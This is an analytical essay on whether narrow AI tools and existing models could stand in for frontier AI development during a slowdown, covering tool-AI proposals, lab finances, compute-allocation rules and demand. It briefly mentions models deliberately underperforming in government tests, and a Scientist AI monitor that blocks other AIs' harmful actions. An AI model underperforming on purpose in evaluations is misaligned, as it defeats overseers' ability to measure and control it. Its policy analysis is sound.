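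Until recently, these systems outperformed physics-based forecasts but also relied on physics-based software to prepare their training data and the starting point of each forecast. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) describes a successor that also learns directly from satellites and weather stations. It issues a new forecast every hour, at a resolution of up to five kilometers. Weather forecasting has improved rapidly for five years without depending on a stronger chatbot.

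Both fields were unusually well suited to narrow AI, though, because each had decades of public data, an exact measure of error, and users who knew how to use better answers. Researchers studying the causes of Alzheimer's disease have no archive of 170,000 correct answers to train a model on.

### What the tool proposals permit

Some researchers would go beyond separate tools for separate fields and build most of the AI economy from systems that lack the most worrying properties. The broadest proposal comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that people want services, such as translating a text or designing a car, and that a large collection of services could together do everything a superintelligent agent could. Each service would have a bounded task and stop when it was done. For example, a translation service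 could become superhuman at translating without acquiring plans of its own.

Drexler's model is awkward for someone who wants to slow the frontier, because one of its services is developing new AI services. AI research could therefore speed itself up with no single agent in charge. That might be safer than a superintelligent agent, but Amodei's proposed speed limits are meant to prevent that acceleration. Drexler also accepts that people could combine services into a dangerous agent, and that agent-like behavior might emerge unintentionally.

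Aguirre's plan draws a firmer line, at systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A bidding bot falls short of that line because it is autonomous but simple, and DeepMind's AlphaGo does because it excelled only at Go. *Engineering the future*, the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* on what to build instead, accepts systems with one of these properties and calls for great care with those that have two. General models at roughly human level could continue, under limits on computing power. Autonomous systems would need a guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof, that they stay within bounds, but engineers can currently prove this only for short programs.

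The AI agent that rewrote the hospital's records software is already general and quite capable, and it can work alone for long stretches. It may be close to the limit Aguirre proposes, so getting more out of existing models could itself need an exemption.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" without agency that would form theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities. Users could ask it what would happen in a world where it did not exist, to keep it from steering events through its predictions. It could help researchers design experiments. It could also estimate the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. Bengio and colleagues expect it to help people build superintelligence more safely later.

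| Proposal | Permits | Rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Services of any strength, including AI research and agents with bounded tasks | Nothing by law; the design avoids one agent with open-ended goals |
| Aguirre | Narrow systems, passive question-answerers, general models at about human level | High autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system |
| Bengio | A general predictor of any strength, and other agents under its supervision | Goals and hidden agency in the predictor itself |

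Only Aguirre's proposal fits easily with slower frontier development. A Scientist AI that matched today's best models in knowledge would need a very large training run, which a cap on training compute would forbid unless regulators made an exception. It is also meant to reason about anything, so it is better seen as a different kind of frontier model than as a narrow alternative to one.

Keep the Future Human argues that humanity could get almost everything it wants from AI tools, but that curing all diseases would take longer without superintelligence, which Aguirre calls "a real cost". He replies that people can wait until superintelligence is safe and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, but that depends on how long they wait. At the present death rate, more than 600 million people would die during a ten-year wait, or one in every 13 now alive.

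### Would tools stay tools?

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks arrangements in which AI gives advice and people act on it would be unstable. He begins *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* with the economics. The person becomes the slow step. If a human overseer takes up half the time of each trading decision, Amdahl's law implies that speeding up the program can never make trading more than twice as fast, and a rival that removes the overseer will win. Customers also want results more than advice. They use a map to get somewhere, and would be happier if the car drove itself.

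The other half of the argument is about intelligence. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think will learn more from the same resources than one that takes in whatever it receives. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern concludes that people who use agents would outcompete those who use tools on both counts.

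AI companies' behavior since then supports the economic half of the argument. They have turned coding assistants that suggested lines into agents that complete whole projects, because customers pay for finished work. But the pressure to build agents is weaker where the product is knowledge. Letting a model order evacuations would not improve its hurricane forecasts, and the hours people spend checking a forecast add little to the days it takes to evacuate a city.

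The weather and protein models also weaken the claim about intelligence. They learned from fixed archives, without exploring, and they beat everything else in their fields. Agency seems to help most when good data don't exist yet and have to be collected. A laboratory searching for a new material might therefore gain a lot from an agent that picks its own experiments.

Gwern accepts that law and fear of disaster can slow the switch to agents but says the pressure to switch will always be there. A ban on the most autonomous general systems would therefore need permanent enforcement, even with cheap, excellent tools available. Such tools could make the ban easier to maintain, because a hospital that already has a good diagnostic tool has less reason to lobby for an exemption.

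Carlsmith guesses that the trade-offs will be harder than Aguirre hopes, though his guess is more about what tools can do than about stability. He thinks the range of narrow, less agentic or short-sighted systems may be large, and that in principle they could provide many of the same benefits as more dangerous ones. But he warns supporters of restraint against playing the trade-offs down. Neither he nor Aguirre estimates how much of the benefit tools would fail to provide, so direct comparisons of specialist systems with general models are better evidence.

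### Specialists against general models

In medicine, general models have caught up with many specialized systems and passed some. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2025) compared two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models on 1,000 test items. The general models did better, and GPT-5 came first. The clinical tools gave less complete answers and took less account of context. The items were exam questions and written conversations, so the comparison doesn't show which product leads to healthier patients.

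Specialist models are still cheaper to run. Google's MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter medical model, scored 87.7% on a set of licensing-exam questions in 2025. It came within three points of DeepSeek R1, a much larger general model, and cost about a tenth as much to run. For a clinic with routine questions and a small budget, the specialist model may be the better choice.

But MedGemma depends on general AI, because Google made it by training its general model Gemma further on medical data. Drexler wrote just before this became the usual way to build a specialized model. Developers now train one general model and adapt it to many fields at little extra cost. In 2025, C2S-Scale, a model of human cells that Google and Yale also built on Gemma, predicted that a particular drug would make some tumor cells more visible to the immune system, and laboratory tests on cells confirmed this. During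 a pause, developers could keep making specialized models from existing general ones, but those models would lack the improvements that a better general model would have brought.

Narrow models are far ahead of general models at predicting weather and protein structure. A single GraphCast weather state contains about 236 million numbers, far too many for a language model to write one word fragment at a time. General models use the narrow models' output instead. Google now feeds WeatherNext 3's forecasts into its Gemini app, so someone who asks the chatbot about the weekend's weather gets the narrow model's forecast.

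In competition mathematics, general models overtook the previous year's best-known specialist systems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, DeepMind's specialist systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They needed up to three days for some problems, and people had to translate the questions into a formal language. In 2025, general models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35, working in ordinary language within the students' time limit. A specialist system from the company Harmonic also solved five of the six problems that year, with proofs a computer could check, so the two approaches were about even at that level.

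Narrow systems seem to outperform general models when the answer has a fixed form and data are plentiful. General models are better at reading, arguing and combining ideas from different fields, which is much of what people hope AI will do in science.

### Narrow and dangerous

A narrow system can still help someone kill many people, as Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their company had a model that proposed drug molecules and avoided toxic ones. When they set it to favor toxicity instead, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold in under six hours. These included the nerve agent VX and molecules the model predicted to be deadlier, though the researchers made none of them.

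In 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford used models from the Evo family to design whole viral genomes, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria and could lead to new treatments. As a precaution, the models' developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data, but someone with the published weights could try to train the models further on those viruses.

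A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a stricter reporting threshold for biological models than for general ones. Developers had to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold about twentyfold.

A design model can propose a dangerous sequence, while a general model can help an amateur with the laboratory work. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Jasper Götting and colleagues asked practical questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 answered 44% correctly, compared with 22% for expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Both kinds of model already exist, so a pause at the frontier would not remove either.

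A program to replace frontier progress with narrow tools should choose its fields carefully. DeepMind can give its cyclone models to everyone with little risk, but releasing a virus-design model as widely would be riskier.

### What only frontier models have supplied

The strongest case for general models comes from mathematical results in autumn 2026. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient method can improve even slightly on the standard approximations, unless a whole class of problems thought to be hard turns out to be easy. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, called the construction completely new. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers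 are distributed, was proved using AI.

On December 2 Anthropic published a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that an internal model found the counterexample and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the proof. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams described how another internal Anthropic model had refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems.

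Specialist theorem provers had produced nothing comparable. Their best-known successes were olympiad problems and some of the easier open questions. Finding a new construction requires combining ideas from distant parts of the literature, which general models do well. The narrow proof checker was still important because it let mathematicians trust the results quickly.

If these proofs had come two years later, mathematicians would have lost something they value, but the direct practical gains are mostly small. One of the refuted assumptions concerned finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The new method lowers the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the time, even before counting the method's overhead.

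The results matter more as evidence of what such models might do in other fields. A model that can find a new idea where hundreds of experts have failed might also find the cause of a disease. If so, narrow systems would be a poor substitute for general models, and Carlsmith's guess would be right about the problems that matter most.

A pause on further training, however, would not take away the models behind these proofs. At least the two Anthropic results came from models that the company had built but not released, and it could still use them to research Alzheimer's disease during a pause. Whether outside scientists could do the same would depend on how safe the models were to release. A pause would give up the discoveries that the next model would make possible, but each frontier advance made before the pause adds to what people can do during it.

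### Cures wait for trials

In medicine, discovering a potential drug is the start of a long process. The company Insilico Medicine used narrow AI systems to find a target for a fatal lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, against it. Reaching a candidate worth developing took about 18 months. The first human study began in 2021, and in 2025 the company published results from a trial with 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 milliliters of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The drug still needed larger trials after that.

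Vaccines can be developed faster, but design still takes up little of the time. Moderna settled on the sequence for its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorized it 11 months later, and factories needed much of the following year to supply the world. A better model could have saved at most two days on the design.

Even though trials are the bottleneck, a pause in AI could delay cures by its full length if the bottleneck is how long trials take. Drugs that win approval take about ten years from their first human trial, according to the trade group BIO. Suppose a stronger model would find a cure in 2027, so that patients get it in 2037. If a pause delays the discovery until 2029, patients get the cure in 2039, too late for those who needed it in the two years between.

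A pause on stronger models matters less when the shortage is in capacity to test or make treatments. If hospitals can test 100 drugs a year and 300 good candidates are already waiting, the 301st would wait three years for testing, so patients lose little from a pause of that length. The same is true of a vaccine waiting for factory space. Where the queue is long, money for trial sites and factories would help more than a better model, and AI could take on some of the paperwork and patient recruitment.

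Stronger models could still help by supplying better drugs for clinical trials. In BIO's figures for 2011 to 2020, 52% of drugs passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. Only 29% of those passed the second, which tests whether the drug works, and after the remaining steps about 8% of the original group won approval. If the second-phase pass rate doubled, the same number of first-phase trials would produce twice as many new medicines.

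AI has not yet clearly improved the odds that a new drug will work. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished the first phase of trials, of which 21 had succeeded. Four of the ten that had finished the second phase had succeeded, but ten drugs are too few to show whether that differs from the usual rate. The tools of that period seem to have been good at designing safe molecules, a task with plenty of data. Drugs usually fail in the second phase because the target turns out not to drive the disease, and there is no dataset of known answers for learning to predict which targets do. A stronger general model might do much better than a narrow one on this kind of problem.

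## Do AI companies race less when existing models earn more?

Patients may lose by waiting for a stronger model, but AI companies largely decide how long that wait lasts. Premise 4 holds for companies only if money from existing models makes them more willing to hold back the next one. Anthropic is a good test because its finances turned around quickly. In December 2025 projections cited by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion. In the first half of 2026, its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash, as Tully (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The S-1 is the document Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public.

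### Where the money goes

Inference earns revenue immediately, while research and training earn nothing until they produce a model people will pay for. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was therefore 85%, the figure Palazzolo highlights in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

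Existing models are therefore very profitable to run, and most of Anthropic's computing bill is for things other than running them. The figures below come from Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the updated filing of November 2. The first-quarter computing cost is the nine-month total minus the costs for the second and third quarters.

| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing |
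|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion. If the whole $2.4 billion cost of serving customers was for computing, paying customers accounted for about 27% of the bill. The other $6.5 billion went to research, training, Anthropic's own use of Claude and probably free users. Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure alone is larger than the whole bill, so it probably includes other research costs such as salaries.

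OpenAI gives customers a larger share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger part in 2024. Research probably still got more computing power than in 2024, even as OpenAI's products succeeded, because the company's total more than quadrupled over the year, from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.74 million. Half of the stock at the end of 2025 was more than twice the entire stock a year earlier.

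Most research computing goes to experiments, and only a small share goes to a new model's final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found this pattern at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. So a company that postpones its next big run can continue most of its research. Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining by six weeks may therefore have been a small sacrifice and may have slowed the company by less than six weeks.

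### Revenue makes a short wait affordable

Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, excluding share-based pay and some other non-cash costs. Without the $6.5 billion it spent on computing that did not serve paying customers, the profit would have been about $8 billion. A company in that position could make more money by pausing training, as long as its customers stayed.

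Anthropic couldn't stop paying for the chips, though. By Tully's count, it has signed computing deals worth $630 billion, and 70% of them can't be canceled. To save money during a pause, it would have to sell the spare computing power to customers, which would help hospitals and other users get more from existing models. Chips can't train a new model while they're serving customers.

Anthropic's contracts give a rough idea of how long it could afford to pause. Sacra counts $895 billion in commitments, including leases that have not started yet. About $70 billion is due in the year after September 2026. By Sacra's estimate, revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could probably get through a one-year pause without any growth. From then until the end of 2030, the commitments average about $116 billion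 a year, so revenue would have to rise by 45% from the October rate to cover them. During a longer pause, all of that growth would have to come from existing models.

### The same revenue pays for the next model

So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have used their success to expand. OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI also planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's computing costs have grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

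This doesn't prove that revenue from existing models caused the spending. Hutcheson (2026) argued in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, based on Anthropic's case, that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. If investors will pay for the next model anyway, another billion dollars of revenue may not bring it forward by much. But investors are more willing to pay when they can see customers paying. The cloud companies that supply the chips also need that revenue. By June, the five largest were on course to spend more on capital projects than their operations brought in, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

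Revenue from existing models can also speed up development after a pause. Strong sales give a company a reason to keep adding chips while it isn't training. This makes a compute overhang more likely, meaning a stock of chips that builds up during a slowdown and allows a sudden jump in training afterwards. If a company's computing power kept growing fourfold a year through a two-year pause, it would end the pause with 16 times as much as it started with. It could then make the whole jump in one step, whereas without the pause it would have trained and tested several models on the way to the same level.

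The size of the jump depends on whether chips can move back from serving customers to training, and mostly they can, because the same kinds of chip do both jobs. Some inference sites lack the very fast links between chips that the largest training runs need, but they can still do much of the work of reinforcement learning, which is running a model many times and scoring the results. A company that served customers throughout a pause could therefore start training again soon after the pause ended, though it would have to cut service or add chips.

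### Losing customers to a better model

Extra revenue makes a company more patient only if the company can keep that revenue while it waits. Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, and Kahn reports that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. According to Sacra, companies often buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new releases come out.

Anthropic's third quarter gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Revenue grew 47%, or $5.4 billion, after growing 144% the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company struggled because many users disliked its recent Opus models while OpenAI's competing model, Astra, was impressive. Price cuts also reduced revenue by about $600 million, and the summer may have been a slow season. Falling behind for a few months slowed Anthropic's growth but didn't stop it, though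 the whole market was growing fast, which can hide a lot of lost business.

A simple model shows what happens to a company that waits alone. Suppose it earns R a month from existing models and waits T months. A rival has just released a better model, and the company loses half of its remaining revenue every h months. During the wait it earns

R × (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

Here are some invented figures for a 12-month wait. The comparison is with a company that keeps its revenue steady by matching its rival.

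| Existing models | Revenue if it keeps up | Revenue if it waits alone | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn 100 a month, half lost every 6 months | 1,200 | 649 | 551 |
| Earn 140 a month, half lost every 6 months | 1,680 | 909 | 771 |
| Earn 140 a month, half lost every 12 months | 1,680 | 1,212 | 468 |

A company with 40% more revenue has more to lose by waiting while its competitors don't. The loss falls only if customers also become slower to leave. A hospital would be slow to leave Claude if its records were connected in a way that worked with no other model, but it would be better off with a connector that worked with any model. So the AI labor that helps the hospital most may do the least to make Anthropic willing to wait.

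If every lab waits, this loss disappears. The company then gives up only the growth its next model would have brought, and it has more revenue from existing models to sustain it in the meantime.

### Would a slower frontier suit the labs?

Some commentators suspected that Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown was good business. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch.

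Ben Thompson, who writes about the strategy of technology companies, makes a more detailed case in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026). He rejects the fears behind the call but believes that Amodei is sincere. He argues that models have improved faster than the labs can deal with the consequences, including the capability overhang, and that slower progress at the frontier would give the labs time to catch up.

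Thompson earlier argued that the labs would be very profitable because a model works best in a harness built for it, as with Claude Code. He has become less sure since he built his own harness and Microsoft chose one that can switch between different companies' models. If customers can swap one model for another, a lab's revenue depends heavily on whether its model is the best that month. Extra time would help the labs build products that are harder to leave, which would mean a larger h in the table.

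If this is right, it supports premise 4, because a company that profits from a slower frontier needs little persuading to slow down. It would still want its rivals to slow down too, and what the labs did next was mixed. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other on September 22. Neither model was a major step up in capability, and Nolan suggested that the main competition might be over everyday business customers. That fits Thompson's account, since both labs were trying to sell more of roughly what they already had.

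Anthropic says its new model, Opus 5.5, matched the company's flagship at a lower cost. Cheaper inference, like faster kernels, can also speed up frontier research.

Price competition also reduces the profits that would make it easier for labs to wait. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, told Fortune that the price war was making it harder for the labs to profit from AI. A joint pause on releasing stronger models would protect a lab's revenue from better rivals, but if the labs went on undercutting one another, an 85% margin might not last. A lab could then escape the price war by releasing a clearly better model, and it would be more tempted to do so the longer the pause went on.

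Anthropic did take some steps on its own, such as starting to work with outside evaluators and adopting the short delays described earlier. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". A year's pause would require giving up much more than these steps did, so they don't show that a profitable lab would accept one.

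### What investors paid for

In November, Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, above the range it had expected, and raised $81 billion. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*), about 19 times its annualized revenue, so investors were paying mainly for growth.

In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments. Mowshowitz interprets the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei's proposed speed limits would therefore restrict something his company's business plan relies on. Mowshowitz also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own, apart from letting in evaluators.

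Shareholders may have less power than usual over the company's pace. A special class of shares lets the founders largely control the company for as long as they stay, so they could accept a lower share price in return for moving more slowly. They can't get out of the computing contracts as easily. More revenue from existing models would help pay for those contracts, but the contracts also give a company a reason to promise investors a stronger model whenever growth slows.

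### A minimum share for customers

A government could instead decide how companies divide their chips. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written by the forecasters whose figures Gan used, proposed this in August 2026. Each frontier company would have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on inference for outside customers, and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes or donates to safety nonprofits. That leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities, including training, experiments and any AI agents that do research.

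If the first figure were set at 100%, the rule would become a pause, because a company couldn't train a frontier model and would have to leave idle any chips that had no customer. The AI Futures Project suggests this as a stopgap because it is the simplest version to order. The 70% and 25% minimums would follow once the government could enforce them.

The publication requirement discourages companies from disguising capabilities work as safety work, which a regulator would struggle to detect because the two overlap. A company that had to publish everything would pay the full cost of the work and share the results with every competitor. However, it might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The forecasters would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, allow some code to stay secret, and raise the minimum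 to 25% if the arrangement worked.

Companies could get around the inference minimum in several ways:

- An outside firm could buy inference, use it to produce training data, and sell the data back. The proposal would bar companies from buying data that outside AI systems generated.
- A company could train on the records of its customers' conversations. The proposal would forbid this as well.
- Before a pause began, a company could generate a large stock of training data to use afterwards. The forecasters list this as a weakness and offer no full remedy.
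- Researchers could keep making inference more efficient by hand, even with no chips for experiments.

To enforce the minimums, auditors would work inside each company with about as much access as its employees, and check that chips reported as serving customers really were. The forecasters think protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough. The government would also measure the companies' best internal models and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast. Companies might make a model underperform in tests, but the forecasters expect auditors to catch most of this.

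Some of the groundwork already exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate their computing power, and says outside evaluators will check Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic has also released a prototype that can prove which model produced an output without revealing the model's weights, according to Sacra, but has no plans to use it yet.

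### How much would it slow progress?

The forecasters modelled the rule from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They assumed that safety research would produce insights worth as much to capabilities as another 5% of computing power. Under this assumption, the rule has the same effect on progress as a 90% inference minimum with no safety requirement.

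In the forecasters' model, most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability. They would rather have it later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can do more of the safety research. Under an alternative in the same proposal, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Progress would be faster at first than under the minimums, but slower once the models were very capable. The forecasters recommend choosing one or the other.

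Their ideal would be a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe a month, with independent assessors judging each company. A company that found a safer way to build models could then move faster. But a government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked. A minimum share of computing power applies equally to everyone, and violations are easier to prove.

A fixed share also limits research less as companies add chips. Cutting research from about half of OpenAI's computing power to 5% would reduce it tenfold, but if the company's total kept growing fourfold a year, research would return to its old level in about 20 months. If the insights from safety research count as another 5%, it would take about 14 months. To prevent this, the government would have to keep raising the minimum, as the forecasters suggest, or cap the absolute amount of computing power used for research.

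### Why a binding rule changes the result

A company that voluntarily gets more out of its existing models can spend the profit however it likes, and rivals can overtake it if it waits. Under the rule, it couldn't use higher profit to increase the share it devotes to research. Its American rivals would face the same limit, so waiting would put it at little disadvantage except against foreign competitors.

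Extra revenue could still pay for some training. If companies split their computing 70% for customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for capabilities, every additional chip for capabilities would require 14 more for customers and five more for safety research. Higher demand for existing models would let companies rent more chips, and a twentieth of them could go to improving the next model. The link between revenue and capabilities would be much weaker than it is today, and an absolute cap on computing for capabilities would remove it.

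The rule would also give AI companies themselves a reason to use AI labor to find new uses for existing models. By the earlier estimate, paying customers account for about 27% of Anthropic's computing bill, so a 70% minimum would require it to devote about 2.6 times as much computing power to customers if its total stayed the same. OpenAI would need to devote about 1.4 times as much, if all of its inference counts toward the minimum. Anthropic would then have a strong reason to connect hospital records and write task-specific checks, since any computing power it couldn't sell to customers would be a large fixed cost. If AI labor found valuable uses for that computing power, the rule would be cheaper to obey and easier for a government to keep in place.

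The rule would still leave a compute overhang. Once the government lifted the rule, a company could immediately raise its capabilities research from 5% of its chips to half. The AI Futures Project calls this kind of unused potential "dry tinder" and worries about it most under international agreements, which could last for years. It has suggested modifying chips so that they can only do inference. Lowering the minimum gradually would also help, since companies would have to test the models from each step before the next one.

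## Does wider use raise or lower the demand for frontier models?

A company that had to use most of its computing power to serve customers would try to attract more of them by cutting prices and connecting more hospitals and offices to existing models. Premise 3 holds if those customers then need the next model less. But a hospital that relies on AI for its letters may start to want a model it can trust with a diagnosis.

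### How much more do people use when prices fall?

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in use when the price rises 1%. At an elasticity of −1.5, a 1% rise in price cuts use by about 1.5%. If the elasticity is constant at −e, use is proportional to p^(−e), where p is the price. Halving the price then multiplies use by 2^e and spending by 2^(e−1).

| Elasticity | Use after the price halves | Spending after the price halves |
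|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| −1 | × 2 | × 1 |
| −1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 |

A rise in use that follows a fall in cost is called a rebound effect. Suppose engineers halve the computing power an answer needs, and the price halves with it. At a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, people ask for 41% more answers, so total computing falls by 29% instead of 50%. At −1.5, they ask for so many more that total computing rises by 41%. This last case, in which greater efficiency increases total use of a resource, is called the Jevons paradox.

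Companies can also cut prices by accepting lower margins. Each answer then takes as many chips as before, so total computing rises by 41% even at an elasticity of −0.5. A price war can therefore increase the load on data centers without a Jevons paradox.

None of this shows which models people want. A useful measure of that is cross-elasticity, which here means the percentage change in the use of frontier models when the price of older or cheaper models rises by 1%. If it is positive, the two are substitutes, and if it is negative, they are complements.

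Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers use 100 units of cheap models and 100 of frontier models. The price of cheap models halves, and their use rises to 283. With a cross-elasticity of 0.5, frontier use falls to 71 and the total rises to 354. With a cross-elasticity of −0.5, frontier use rises to 141 and the total to 424. Total use rises in both cases, but cheap models replace frontier use only in the first. Economists have studied how a model's price affects its own use more closely than how it affects the use of other models, so most of the evidence on premise 3 is indirect.

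### What happens when a new model arrives

Some of the best evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks daily use of the marketplace from January 11 to April 11, 2025, and examines what happened to other models around three releases. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) repeats the analysis with data through December.

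Developers took up all three models quickly, and use settled within a few weeks. The effects on other models differed:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a frontier model from Anthropic, took its users almost entirely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rival companies' models hardly lost any.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model well short of the frontier, soon became one of the most used models on the site. None of the other leading models lost noticeable use to it.
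- Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's frontier model, also grew without an obvious drop elsewhere at first, though the early version was free and Google limited how much anyone could use it. In the longer data, use of Claude 3.7 and a DeepSeek model stopped growing as Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ground.

The Flash release is the most relevant to premise 3 and the least encouraging. A cheap model brought in a great deal of new use, as AI labor is meant to do under the proposal, and the stronger models kept their customers. But comparing the 20 days before and after a release could easily miss a slow shift, and the method assumes that nothing else changed in those weeks. If a large app joined OpenRouter at the same time, the market would appear to have grown because of the release.

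The Claude release shows that some customers move to a better model as soon as they can. Anthropic tends to charge about the same for each new Sonnet, so these customers gave up nothing by moving. Their speed therefore isn't evidence of how much they would have paid for the improvement or how badly they would have missed it.

Total use on OpenRouter also stayed on trend when most major models came out. The one clear exception was Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model from xAI. So pausing frontier releases for a few months probably wouldn't stop people from finding more uses for AI.

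Some customers stop looking for a better model. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. People who started later left much faster. *State of AI* attributes this to early users having a job no previous model could do and building their systems around the first one that could. If so, each frontier release satisfies some customers for a long time, though about 60% of these early users had left within five months.

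### Three estimates of elasticity, and why they disagree

Aubakirova and colleagues also plotted each model's price against its use. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06. Taken literally, this elasticity implies that halving the price of AI would raise its use by about 4%.

Comparing use across models doesn't show how customers respond to price alone, because expensive models are usually better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but people used about one and a half times as much of it because they were paying for quality. In the same study, Aubakirova and colleagues see "some evidence" of a Jevons effect, because developers built the cheap, fast models into a wide range of software and total use of those models rose sharply. They didn't test this formally.

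To hold quality fixed, Demirer and colleagues compared companies selling access to the same open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough chips can run it, and several companies often sell access to it at different prices. The researchers compared these companies day by day, controlling for speed and for how much text each could handle at once.

| Comparison | Elasticity | Use if the price halves | Spending if the price halves |
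|---|---|---|---|
| Different models (Aubakirova and colleagues) | about −0.06 | × 1.04 | × 0.52 |
| Different models and sellers on the same day (Demirer and colleagues) | −0.55 | × 1.46 | × 0.73 |
| Sellers of the same model (Demirer and colleagues) | −1.08 | × 2.11 | × 1.06 |
| The same, allowing for lasting differences between sellers | −1.11 | × 2.16 | × 1.08 |

The last two figures overstate how much the whole market responds to price, although they look like a weak Jevons effect. When one seller of a DeepSeek model cuts its price, much of its new business comes from other sellers of that model. If they all cut their prices together, none would gain business from the others. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so customers don't decide part of the response. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity of the whole market is well below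 1 in the short run, which is evidence against a Jevons effect.

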